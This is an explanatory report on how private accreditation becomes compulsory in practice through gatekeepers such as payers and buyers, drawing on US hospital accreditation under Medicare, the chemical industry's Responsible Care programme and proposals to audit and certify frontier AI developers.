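# Private accreditation of AI developers and where its compulsory force comes from

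## What accreditation is, and when it is compulsory in practice

Accreditation is a private body's formal finding, renewed at intervals, that an organisation as a whole meets a published standard. Hospitals, universities and medical schools all seek it. The accreditor sends people to examine the organisation, compares what they find with the standard, and grants or refuses approval. In most such fields no general law requires accreditation, yet most organisations seek it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed something close to this for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Private auditors would examine each company's safety and security practices as a whole, and insurers and government purchasers would give the companies reasons to agree. The proposal raises the questions of whether such a company could refuse in practice and, if it could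 not, whether the resulting accreditation would be an accurate guide to its safety.

American hospitals are the usual model. The Joint Commission, a private organisation, has accredited them for more than 70 years. Its *Hospital Accreditation Fact Sheet* reports that it accredits about 3,800 hospitals, roughly 80 percent of all hospitals in the country and 85 percent of accredited ones. If both percentages are based on the same count of hospitals, only about 6 percent are unaccredited. Yet the law does not require accreditation. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Application From The Joint Commission* (2025), a notice from the federal agency that runs Medicare (public health insurance, mainly for people over 65), describes it as "voluntary", and a hospital can qualify for Medicare payments through a state agency inspection instead, though few do.

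### Audit, attestation, certification, accreditation

Much of the vocabulary comes from two non-governmental bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish technical standards together. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils requirements set in advance. An auditor could report the result only to the client. Attestation is the further step of issuing a statement that the requirements have been met, based on a decision that they have. The standard cautions that such a statement "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees."

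The term for a statement of conformity depends on who makes it. A company that attests to its own conformity makes a declaration. Certification comes from an outside body that is independent of the company and has no interest as a user in what is being assessed. ISO/IEC places customers who inspect their suppliers between the two, along with government purchasing offices and regulators acting for consumers, and has no special word for the statements they issue.

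A certificate covers a product, a system or a management process, while accreditation covers the organisation. ISO and IEC, however, use "accreditation" only for assessors, to mean an outside attestation that a testing or certifying body is competent, impartial and consistent. By that definition, the Joint Commission certifies hospitals rather than accrediting them, and the nearest thing to accreditation is the federal government's approval of the Joint Commission. This report uses "accreditation" in the hospital sense and "recognition body" for an organisation that decides which assessors are competent, although such organisations often have "accreditation" in their names.

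### The chain from standard to certificate

In January 2025, for example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within a company (Anthropic, 2025). The standard, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023, requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. ISO does not issue certificates itself. Schellman Compliance, a private certifier approved by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American recognition body, issued Anthropic's certificate.

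Each level has its own standards. ISO/IEC 17011 sets requirements for recognition bodies. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers organisations such as Schellman that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 17065 covers those that certify products, processes and services. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems. An international organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation, sits above the recognition bodies. It took over the work of two older bodies on January 1, 2026, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.

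The hospital chain is shorter, because the Joint Commission both writes the standard and does the examining.

| Role | Anthropic's AI management certificate | Accreditation of an American hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setter | ISO and IEC | The Joint Commission |
| Recognition body | ANAB | CMS, the Medicare agency |
| Assessor | Schellman | The Joint Commission |
| Assessed organisation | Anthropic | The hospital |

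The levels above the assessed company are mostly voluntary too. ISO's *How to become a certification body* strongly recommends that certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, but lets them decide whether to seek a recognition body's approval. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) confirms that most countries don't require this approval, though many certifiers seek it to show that someone outside has checked their competence. Some obtain several approvals. By March 2026 the British certifier BSI had approval for ISO/IEC 42001 work from American, British and Dutch recognition bodies, which BSI (2026) advertised as a world first. Certifiers therefore present the same puzzle as hospitals, because they submit to an examination they could decline. According to ISO/IEC, a recognition body's authority can come from government, contracts, the owner of a certification scheme, or the market's acceptance.

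There is still little accreditation of the bodies that audit AI developers. Bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 can be accredited, but that standard covers management processes. Brundage and colleagues want a new non-profit "auditor of auditors" for whole-company safety audits. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's standing.

### What an accreditor can do by itself

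An accreditor can publish its standard. It can withhold, suspend or withdraw approval, and announce that it has done so. It can also change the standard's requirements. Mondaq's *Joint Commission Announces Key Accreditation Updates For 2026* describes how the Joint Commission planned to remove more than 700 requirements from its hospital programme for 2026 and let anyone read the standards for free.

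A private accreditor cannot fine a hospital, close it, or search it without consent. Joint Commission surveyors arrive unannounced at least once every 36 months, but they can enter because the hospital agreed to admit them when it applied for accreditation. A hospital that refused them entry would lose its accreditation, and the accreditor could do nothing more to it.

The accreditor also does not always use its power. A 2017 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, summarised by Advisory Board (2018), a health care research company, found that the Joint Commission had not modified or revoked accreditation where state inspectors found safety violations. Some hospitals kept full accreditation despite being barred from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. This reflects poorly on the accreditor. It also shows that the government's sanction is separate from the accreditor's,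 since the government cut off these hospitals' Medicaid money without waiting for the accreditor to act.

The serious harm from losing accreditation therefore has to come from someone else. This is the gatekeeper, a party whose money, insurance, business or permission the organisation needs, and which can require accreditation before providing it. Accreditation has compulsory force when no law requires it but gatekeepers make refusing it more harmful than an organisation can bear.

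Compulsory force depends on the organisation as much as on the accreditor. A general hospital would be ruined if it ignored a demand that a clinic whose patients all pay cash can safely ignore. Compulsory force also depends on the alternatives. A state inspection also qualifies a hospital for Medicare, so Medicare's money can at most force the hospital to be inspected by someone, and the Joint Commission's large share needs some further explanation. High uptake alone is weak evidence of compulsion, because organisations may also seek accreditation when they find it useful or cheap.

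Where accreditation is compulsory in practice, an accreditor's own rules can become compulsory along with the government's. Medicare requires an accreditor's standards to be at least as strict as its own, and the accreditor may go further. During the Joint Commission's latest application for federal approval, one commenter complained that it required door latches and fire ratings that the federally adopted fire code does not, at extra cost to the hospitals it accredits, and asked the government to restrain it. CMS answered that the Joint Commission may exceed the federal baseline, and approved it until July 2030.

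### Five grades of state involvement

"Private" accreditation covers arrangements in which the government does very different amounts of work. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, separate a government's "power of the pen", meaning laws and regulations, from its "power of the purse", meaning purchasing, taxes and grants. The cases need a somewhat finer scale:

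- The state is absent. Private parties make the demand and bear the trouble of enforcing it. ISO/IEC 42001 comes close to this when one company asks it of another. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, described the certificate in 2026 as a trust mark for nervous corporate customers.
- The state is a buyer. It attaches a condition to what it purchases, as any large customer might. FedRAMP, the American government's security programme for cloud services, works like this. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists separate versions of ChatGPT and of its developer platform that meet FedRAMP's terms, and a company with no federal customers can ignore the programme.
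- The state recognises private findings. It has requirements of its own and accepts an accreditor's finding as proof that an organisation meets them. American health care calls this deemed status. State agencies do something similar when they take a Joint Commission survey in place of their own routine licensing inspection, which The Joint Commission's *Federal Deemed Status Fact Sheet* describes as the most common form of state reliance on its work.
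- The state threatens regulation. No rule exists yet, and an industry accepts private assessment partly to keep one away.
- The state writes a mandate. The law orders the assessment, even if a private body carries it out. Some American states make accreditation a condition of a health care licence. In AI, Faveri and colleagues cite a New York City law of 2021 that forbids employers to use automated hiring tools without an independent bias audit within the past year.

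Recognition gives the state a reason to police the accreditor. Accreditors oversee more than 9,000 American health care providers and suppliers, according to CMS (2026). In June 2026 the agency issued a rule that tightens its supervision of accreditors and addresses their conflicts of interest. The rule takes effect in June 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026). Europe is moving towards a form of recognition for AI, but of a standard rather than an accreditor's finding. CEPA reports that European standards bodies published a quality-control standard for high-risk AI in July 2026. Once the European Commission formally recognises it, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the relevant parts of the EU's AI Act.

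Threatened regulation is the hardest of these to identify, since it depends on motives that companies rarely state. A 2026 White House executive order is an ambiguous case. Under it, developers can give the government limited access to certain models shortly before release, for national security and cybersecurity testing. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), by BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs industry self-regulation schemes, stresses how heavily the order relies on cooperation. But on June 12, soon after the order, the government took export control action over the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models. A developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model would probably bear that in mind.

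Mandates serve here only as a contrast, since organisations plainly submit to a statutory assessment because the law compels them. People more often misunderstand arrangements that they call private but in which the state is a buyer or recogniser. The obvious example is the Joint Commission, whose standards and surveyors are private but which relies on Medicare for both money and legal recognition. It also works under more than one grade of compulsion, because hospitals may choose accreditation while the federal agency requires it of suppliers of home medical equipment and advanced diagnostic imaging. Government pressure accounts for part of the hospital record, so that record alone cannot show what private pressure would achieve in a scheme for AI developers that leaves the state out.

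### The frontier AI developers

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best available, and frontier AI developers as the companies that train such models or significantly extend their capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples, but a company can drop out of the group if its models stop improving. These developers already accept a fair amount of outside assessment. OpenAI lists independent audits of most of its business products against security and privacy frameworks such as SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, and Anthropic reports similar credentials. These audits and credentials concern the protection of information, not whether a model behaves safely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's cloud business also hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which confirm that a process for managing AI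 risk exists. CEPA points out that they do not guarantee that nobody can misuse the model. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then addressed. Private evaluators also sometimes get access to non-public information, usually under one-off contracts that leave the developer considerable influence over timing, scope and publication. None of this is accreditation in the sense used for hospitals, because each assessment covers a product, a management process or a particular model rather than the safety of the developer as a whole.

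## How a voluntary certificate becomes a condition of doing business

A gatekeeper's demand can force an organisation to meet an accreditor's standard, rather than merely hold its certificate, only under three conditions:

1. The organisation loses at least as much by refusing accreditation as it would spend on getting it.
2. The gatekeeper loses less by turning away an unaccredited supplier than it gains.
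3. The accreditor is willing to withdraw accreditation from a client that pays its fees.

### What refusal costs the organisation

A short formula expresses the organisation's side of the matter. It complies when

q·s·(1−a)·m·R + P ≥ C

The left side is roughly what the organisation gives up each year by staying unaccredited. C is the yearly cost of accreditation, including any delay to the organisation's work. R is yearly revenue, s is the share of it that comes from gatekeepers that demand accreditation, and a is the part of that share the organisation could replace with business from elsewhere. Losing revenue also removes some expenses, so m is the margin lost on each dollar of lost revenue. The chance that gatekeepers enforce their demand is q, and P is any savings on insurance or capital that accreditation brings.

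The formula is a simplification made for this explanation. It covers one year at a time and treats all gatekeepers as equally likely to enforce. The hospital figures below are hypothetical.

| Symbol | Meaning | Most payers insist | Few payers insist |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Yearly revenue | $400m | $400m |
| s | Share from gatekeepers that demand accreditation | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| a | Part of that share replaceable elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.5 |
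| m | Margin lost | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| q | Chance of enforcement | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| P | Savings on insurance or capital | 0 | 0 |
| | Expected yearly loss from refusing | about $43.7m | $1.5m |
| C | Yearly cost of accreditation | $2m | $2m |

In the first case, 45 percent of $400m is $180m. The hospital could replace a tenth of that, which leaves $162m at risk. If it loses 30 cents on each of those dollars, the damage would be $48.6m, and a 90 percent chance of enforcement brings the expected loss to about $43.7m. Complying costs only $2m, so the hospital is clearly better off doing so. In the second case, the hospital expects to lose $1.5m by refusing and would spend $2m on complying, so accreditation is no longer effectively compulsory.

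A hospital that stood to lose $2.1m would also comply, but it would still have a choice. Accreditation is compulsory in practice only if refusing it would cause a loss that the organisation could not absorb. Suppose the first hospital normally ends the year with a surplus of $20m. Refusing accreditation would save it $2m but lose it $43.7m, turning the surplus into a deficit of nearly $22m. The loss is this large because m is much higher than the hospital's ordinary profit margin of 5 percent. When patients leave, the hospital still has to pay for its buildings and most of its staff.

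The inequality also holds when s is zero if P exceeds C. The organisation then seeks accreditation because it is worth having, without any gatekeeper compelling it.

### What the gatekeeper and the accreditor stand to lose

A gatekeeper that insists on accreditation doesn't have to inspect suppliers itself, probably avoids some bad ones, and can defend its choice if something goes wrong. But it loses whatever unaccredited suppliers had to offer. A health insurer that contracts with ten hospitals in a city can drop one fairly easily, but it would struggle to drop the only hospital in a rural county because its members would have nowhere else to go. The rural hospital will therefore expect an exception, so even a strict written policy puts little pressure on it to get accredited. The same is true of any supplier with few substitutes, which may include a frontier AI developer.

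The accreditor's willingness to withdraw approval determines whether the organisation has to meet the standard or only hold the certificate. If $1.8m of the hospital's $2m goes on meeting the standard and the rest on fees and paperwork, a hospital that skips the work saves $1.8m and risks losing $43.7m. On money alone, it will do the work if it thinks the chance of losing accreditation for skipping it is above about 4 percent.

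Withdrawing accreditation is such a severe penalty that it is hard to use. An accreditor that ruins a hospital loses a client and may deprive a town of its emergency department. The *Wall Street Journal* found that the Joint Commission left accreditation untouched at hospitals with known safety violations, as one would expect from an accreditor in that position. If hospitals come to believe that accreditation is almost never withdrawn, they will still need the certificate but will no longer have to meet the standard behind it.

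### Tipping

Each gatekeeper that starts to demand accreditation raises s for every organisation it deals with. Suppose each gatekeeper accounts for 3 percent of the second hospital's revenue, with half of the affected revenue replaceable and a 50 percent chance of enforcement, as before. If one gatekeeper demands accreditation, the hospital expects to lose $0.9m by refusing. A second raises the expected loss to $1.8m, still below the $2m cost. A third raises it to $2.7m, so the hospital gives in, and one certificate satisfies all three.

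After that point the process tends to reinforce itself. The organisation has fewer places to take its business, so a falls as s rises. Gatekeepers that have not yet joined can do so more easily, because most suppliers now hold the certificate and requiring it excludes few of them. The first gatekeeper to insist on the certificate, by contrast, has few accredited suppliers to choose from, and its demand alone may be too small to create more. A scheme can therefore stall even though every gatekeeper would be happy to require the certificate if the others already did. A very large buyer can overcome this alone if its own share of revenue is large enough.

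Accreditation has long been a condition of doing business in American higher education. *Accreditation, Professional Interest and the Public Interest*, from the Council for Higher Education Accreditation, describes students who will consider only accredited institutions, public and private funders who will pay only accredited institutions, and colleges that accept transfer credit only from accredited programmes. The council offers these facts as proof that accreditation serves the public, but they fall short of proof. A student has good reason to avoid an unaccredited college simply because funders and other colleges do, whatever accreditation reveals about the teaching. Once enough gatekeepers rely on a certificate, each has a reason to keep relying on it that has little to do with its accuracy.

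### Where scholars locate the pressure

Legal scholars in the 1990s saw private accreditation largely as a tool of government. Havighurst (1994), in *The Place of Private Accrediting Among the Instruments of Government*, was struck by how far the American economy relies on private organisations, rather than public regulators, to set quality standards for products and services. He noted that political scientists group such bodies with "quangos", or quasi-autonomous nongovernmental organisations. Jost (1994), in *Medicare and the Joint Commission on Accreditation of Healthcare Organizations*, examined the economic and political forces behind Medicare's acceptance of the Joint Commission's findings. He concluded that the Joint Commission should apply its standards more rigorously and be more accountable to the public. On this view, the government is the gatekeeper that matters, and the concern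 is that public money can make hospitals seek accreditation without making the accreditor strict.

Political scientists who study the environment have been more interested in schemes that do without the state, which Cashore (2002), in *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance*, called "non-state market-driven" governance. In these schemes, such as forest certification, nongovernmental organisations write rules for responsible environmental and social practice, then use the supply chain to reward companies that follow them and pressure those that don't. Pacific Institute's *Literature Review on Voluntary* (2013) stresses that authority in these schemes comes from companies along the supply chain, each of which decides for itself whether to comply. The schemes are therefore more fragile than Medicare's arrangement, which the government can keep in place by law, because a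 retailer can drop a certificate when it becomes expensive.

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) similarly observe that the organisations that write technical standards for AI have no power to impose them, so market forces decide most of the adoption. They still favour private standards. They concede that the standards are not binding and that industry may capture the process of writing them, but they think these problems are more manageable than the slowness and limited expertise of traditional regulation. Their argument depends on the market rewarding adoption.

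Sociologists have questioned whether organisations make this kind of calculation at all. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three processes that make organisations in the same field alike. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, especially for resources. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to imitate others, and DiMaggio and Powell expected it to be stronger where goals are ambiguous or technology is uncertain. Normative pressure comes through the professions, whose members carry shared ideas of proper practice from one employer to the next. DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main force behind bureaucracy.

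The formula explains only the first of these pressures well. A hospital whose payers don't care about accreditation might still seek it because respected hospitals have it, or because its doctors would be embarrassed to work without it. DiMaggio and Powell offered their account as a set of hypotheses that others had to test.

In *When accreditation standards change*, Casile and Davis-Blake studied how public and private organisations responded when an accreditor revised its standards. An organisation's market niche and its ties to the accreditor affected the response in both groups, but the prospect of economic gain had more effect on private organisations than on public ones. Expected economic gain is therefore a better guide to how a private company will respond than to how a state institution will, though even for companies it leaves out the influence of their ties to the accreditor.

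### Responsible Care, a programme without sanctions

If imitation and professional norms were strong enough, a private scheme might change behaviour without any gatekeeper or penalty. The American chemical industry tried something close to this. In October 1989 its main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme named Responsible Care. The whole industry's reputation had suffered after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash, in a National Academies chapter on such codes, explains that trade associations supervised their members in this way only in industries that the public and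 government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

The association's members, about 180 companies, had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. According to King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, this committed them to little, because the codes prescribed activities but let each company choose its own targets. One code called for continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, so a company could have satisfied it by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress every year and reported it over the chief executive's signature, with no outside check required. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled any for this.

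It was reasonable to predict that such a programme would improve its members' conduct. Executives might be ashamed to lag behind their peers, and they might absorb new values and learn better techniques from one another at the thousands of meetings the association held each year. It was also reasonable to predict that poor performers would join for cover and then do very little. Membership would make it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad, and after an accident a company could cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

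King and Lenox tested both predictions with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their emissions. They used the years 1987 to 1996 and a sample of 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. For each facility they added up its releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity:

E = Σ w·e

Here e is how many pounds of a chemical the facility released in a year. The weight w is one divided by the threshold, in pounds, at which an accidental release requires emergency action. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.

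A large factory usually emits more than a small one, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated each facility's expected emissions from its size, sector and year, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that figure. They averaged the results across each company's facilities, giving larger ones more weight, and compared the yearly improvement of members and non-members.

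Members were larger, better known and more specialised in chemicals than non-members. They were also dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, as one would expect if some had joined for protection. After 1990 they improved more slowly. On the relative measure, their yearly improvement was 0.045 lower than that of similar non-members, about a ninth of the standard deviation across companies.

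This difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. That stricter test has limited power because it can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them improve faster than non-members.

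The industry's overall toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among companies outside Responsible Care and by about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped most by directing critics' attention to non-members.

The study's models explain only a small part of the variation in improvement, and its emissions data don't measure worker safety or preparation for accidents, which the codes also covered. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others did, and so looked dirtier in 1990 than they were. If so, their slower progress afterwards could partly reflect having less left to clean up. Even with these doubts, the study is a serious problem for anyone who expects peer pressure alone to improve members' performance.

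The formula helps explain why companies joined. Responsible Care offered legitimacy and a kind of informal insurance, which both count toward P, and it kept C low by letting members set their own targets. This made it attractive even to companies whose customers didn't demand membership. But members faced no real prospect of losing their membership. King and Lenox contrast the programme with the nuclear operators' association, which was backed by a federal regulator that could shut down a plant. They propose that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier, who can see what companies are doing and have no stake in protecting them.

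*Policing Pollution* (1994), a study for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already identified the programme's collective action problems. Lenox (2004) later explained, in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, that the harm from failed self-regulation often falls on the industry as a whole, so an individual company is tempted to leave the effort to others.

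The industry replied that the programme had changed. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its defenders said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. They also pointed out that the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative, though this is evidence of its reputation rather than its effect on pollution. In the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, Nick Basta praised the mandatory compliance and auditing that the programme had added, and compared it favourably with industries whose measures were still voluntary.

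King came to see Responsible Care as a partial success. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, he cites a federal government report that credits his work with Lenox for directly helping to improve the programme. He also argues that effective programmes discipline their members with the help of nongovernmental organisations or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. The later reforms gave Responsible Care some of what it had lacked, but they came after 1996, so the original data cannot show whether they reduced emissions.

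### The case for an AI certificate

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) want independent certification of AI systems to have the market consequences that Responsible Care lacked. The Digital Trust Council, to which one of them belongs, published their paper, *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, in July. They argue that buyers cannot tell a trustworthy AI system from one that is only marketed as trustworthy, so they discount everyone's claims equally, and a company that spends heavily on safety cannot charge more for it. Investors have the same difficulty. They cite a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners in which 73 percent thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

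In their view, voluntary disclosure does not solve the problem. A company that documents its system's weaknesses gives plaintiffs and competitors material to use against it, while a rival that keeps quiet avoids that risk. A certificate from an independent body could show quality without exposing the candid company in the same way.

One comparison of ten existing instruments, including laws, management standards, benchmarks and labels, found that only the Swiss Digital Trust Label sent a strong signal to the market. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, received no credit on this measure. That seems too harsh, since several leading developers have taken the trouble to obtain the certificate.

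Their proposed certificate would cover AI systems in actual use, and its higher tiers would require evidence that a system benefits people as well as avoiding harm. They acknowledge that the certificate may not matter if buyers care more about price, speed and convenience. They therefore propose building it into purchasing rules, investors' checks, insurance pricing and regulation, because a signal outside these systems will remain "commercially weak". They point to SOC 2, the security framework against which many software companies are audited. No law required it, but it became close to mandatory when corporate customers began to require independent security reports from suppliers. They argue that labels in other sectors also get their force from the market and policy conditions around them.

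This is a sound account of where the pressure would have to come from, but it doesn't explain why any gatekeeper would go first. Papakonstantinou and colleagues don't estimate what a buyer or insurer would lose by turning away an uncertified AI supplier, and early movers would have few certified suppliers to choose from. The proposed tiers would help somewhat, because the lowest would rely on evidence that many responsible companies already produce, making it easier to join. But a buyer who asks only for "a certificate" would get that lowest tier, and the more demanding tiers would remain voluntary until some gatekeeper specifically required them.

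## Payment: how Medicare and student aid made accreditation hard to refuse

In 1965 Congress created Medicare, a single buyer that very few American general hospitals could do without, and the law named one private accreditor, the Joint Commission, as a way to qualify for its payments. Federal law supplies the money that makes the Joint Commission's approval valuable and requires the government to accept such findings.

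### Why Congress turned to a private accreditor

Congress wanted some assurance that a hospital was safe before Medicare paid it, but neither the states nor the Joint Commission covered every hospital adequately. McGeary's *Medicare Conditions of Participation and Accreditation for Hospitals* describes uneven state licensing in the early 1960s. Only 37 states inspected hospitals every year, fewer than 30 looked at medical staffing and practices, and Delaware didn't license hospitals at all. The Joint Commission, which medical and hospital associations had founded in 1951 to take over an older programme run by surgeons, accredited 4,308 of 7,123 US hospitals. The rest held about a third of the beds, and most were small rural hospitals or run for profit. If Medicare had paid only accredited hospitals, many of the people it insured would have had no covered hospital nearby. Policymakers also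 did not want to create a national force of federal inspectors.

The law therefore gave hospitals two ways to qualify. Section 1861 of the Social Security Act set some basic requirements, such as keeping clinical records and having a registered nurse supervise nursing around the clock, and allowed the federal health department to add others. Together these rules are called the conditions of participation, and a hospital has to meet them before Medicare will pay it. A hospital could be inspected against them by a state agency acting on the federal government's behalf. Or it could be accredited by the Joint Commission, and under section 1865 it then automatically counted as meeting nearly all of them. This "deemed status" spared the hospital a government inspection.

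Congress also barred the department from setting standards higher than the Joint Commission's, except for reviews of whether patients needed hospital care. Alpert, Li and Ham (2022), in *Memo on The Joint Commission*, point out that this made the accreditor's standards a ceiling for the whole industry. Officials had assured hospitals since 1961 that accreditation would be enough for Medicare, and they were under great pressure to enroll as many hospitals as possible before benefits began on July 1, 1966.

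That pressure also weakened the state route. By the end of September 1966, about 2,700 unaccredited hospitals had applied. According to McGeary, the government certified some 2,400 of them, though only 15 percent were free of significant deficiencies. It admitted 1,556 on the understanding that they would fix their problems, and another 545 that did not comply because patients in their areas needed a hospital.

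### From survey to payment

A hospital that takes the private route today goes through these steps:

1. It chooses an accreditor whose hospital programme CMS has approved. It applies and, in most cases, pays a fee.
2. The accreditor's surveyors arrive unannounced and compare the hospital with the accreditor's standards.
3. The hospital submits a plan to correct any deficiencies they find, and the accreditor follows up.
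4. The accreditor grants accreditation. CMS then treats the hospital as meeting the conditions of participation, and Medicare can pay it.
5. The accreditor surveys the hospital again within 36 months.

A state agency can still inspect a hospital that has deemed status, either after a complaint or to check the accreditor's work. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026) explains how state inspectors grade what they find. A standard-level deficiency breaches part of a condition but is not serious enough to count as a breach of the whole. A condition-level deficiency substantially limits the hospital's capacity to give adequate care, or harms patients' health and safety. The most serious finding, immediate jeopardy, means that a breach has caused or is likely to cause serious injury, harm, impairment or death.

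Under the current section 1865, which appears in the Social Security Administration's *Effect of Accreditation*, a hospital stops counting as compliant once the government notifies it that it has significant deficiencies. If a state inspection found the problem, the state agency, rather than the accreditor, monitors the corrections. If the hospital fails to correct a condition-level deficiency, CMS may end its Medicare agreement, which stops its Medicare payments. The hospital can also lose Medicaid payments, because Medicaid sometimes requires Medicare approval.

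Losing accreditation and losing payment are therefore separate events. A hospital that loses its accreditation can ask the state agency to certify it, and it keeps its Medicare income if it passes. CMS (2026) also lists as a concern that a provider expelled from Medicare can keep its accreditation. According to a CMS (2026) memo to state agencies, from June 2027 accreditors will have to withdraw accreditation from any provider that Medicare has terminated, and a terminated provider will have to spend a period under state supervision before it can return.

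Section 1865 forbids the government to disclose most accreditation surveys unless they relate to enforcement action, so patients usually learn whether a hospital is accredited but not what the surveyors found.

### Why most hospitals choose a private survey

A hospital can keep its Medicare revenue without accreditation if it passes a state inspection, which has the same effect as setting *a* close to 1 in the earlier formula. Yet Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported during the COVID-19 pandemic that nine in ten hospitals met the federal standards through one of four private accreditors.

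Figures that McGeary gives for 1980 help to narrow down the explanation. They cover only hospitals that took part in Medicare:

| Beds | Hospitals in Medicare | Accredited | Share accredited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 1,772 | 679 | 38% |
| 50–99 | 1,607 | 1,253 | 78% |
| 100–199 | 1,444 | 1,366 | 95% |
| 200–499 | 1,523 | 1,482 | 97% |
| 500 or more | 399 | 392 | 98% |

Every hospital in the table had access to Medicare's money, but the large ones were more than twice as likely as the smallest to be accredited, so something that varies with size must explain the difference. Paying for a survey and preparing for it are harder for a 40-bed hospital. A large city hospital also competes for doctors and patients with others that are accredited.

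About 60 percent of hospitals already had Joint Commission accreditation when Medicare was created, although no federal payment depended on it. By about 1990, roughly 77 percent of hospitals participating in Medicare were accredited. Medicare probably contributed to the increase, but it cannot explain why the first 60 percent joined. Those hospitals kept using a survey they already knew, which now also qualified them for Medicare.

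Most states also accept the private survey for licensing, so one visit can serve both purposes. California and New Jersey do their own licensing inspections, as Alpert and colleagues note, so a hospital there has less to gain from accreditation. The Joint Commission says that organisations that file annual cost reports with Medicare may include its fees among their costs. This is worth less than it once was, because Medicare now pays for most hospital stays at rates set in advance rather than reimbursing each hospital's actual costs.

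Some hospitals may also have thought the private survey was better. In 1979 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that state surveys were less reliable and less effective than the Joint Commission's. It recommended paying the Joint Commission to do all the surveys.

Alpert and colleagues attribute most hospitals' choice of the Joint Commission over other accreditors to the statute. It approved the Joint Commission automatically, while any rival had to apply to the government for recognition and could later lose it. A hospital that chose a rival therefore took a small risk of losing a very large part of its income, with no obvious benefit.

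### The end of the Joint Commission's special position

The arrangement came under attack within a few years. Around 1970 the Joint Commission gave provisional one-year accreditation to Boston City Hospital, D.C. General and several other large urban hospitals despite widespread publicity about poor patient care. Some consumer groups sued the government, arguing that delegating Medicare certification to a private body was unconstitutional. In 1972 Congress authorized the health department to set higher standards than the Joint Commission's, inspect a sample of accredited hospitals each year, and expel those that failed.

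The Joint Commission had meanwhile raised its standards. McGeary reports that the Commission felt the government had usurped its role of guaranteeing a minimum, since Medicare's conditions of participation largely copied the Commission's requirements. In 1966 it decided to aim for the best achievable care instead, and its standards grew from 10 pages in 1965 to 152 in the 1970 manual. This is evidence that an accreditor with guaranteed customers does not always let its written standards slide.

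But the 1972 reforms applied mainly to hospitals. The government could expel a hospital from Medicare if the Joint Commission had wrongly approved it, while the Joint Commission's hospital programme kept its place in the law however badly it performed. GAO (2004) found serious limitations in the programme and reported that informal pressure from CMS had not fixed them. It suggested that Congress give CMS the same authority over the programme that CMS had over every other Medicare accreditation programme.

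In July 2008 Congress overrode President Bush's veto to pass the Medicare Improvements for Patients and Providers Act. Section 125 removed the Joint Commission's automatic status and required it to apply for recognition like any other accreditor. Credentialing Resource Center's *Medical Staff Alert* (2008) notes that the act allowed two years for the change so that no accredited hospital would suffer a gap. In September 2008 CMS approved a new competitor, DNV Healthcare, part of a Norwegian organisation that began in the 19th century by setting standards for insuring ships.

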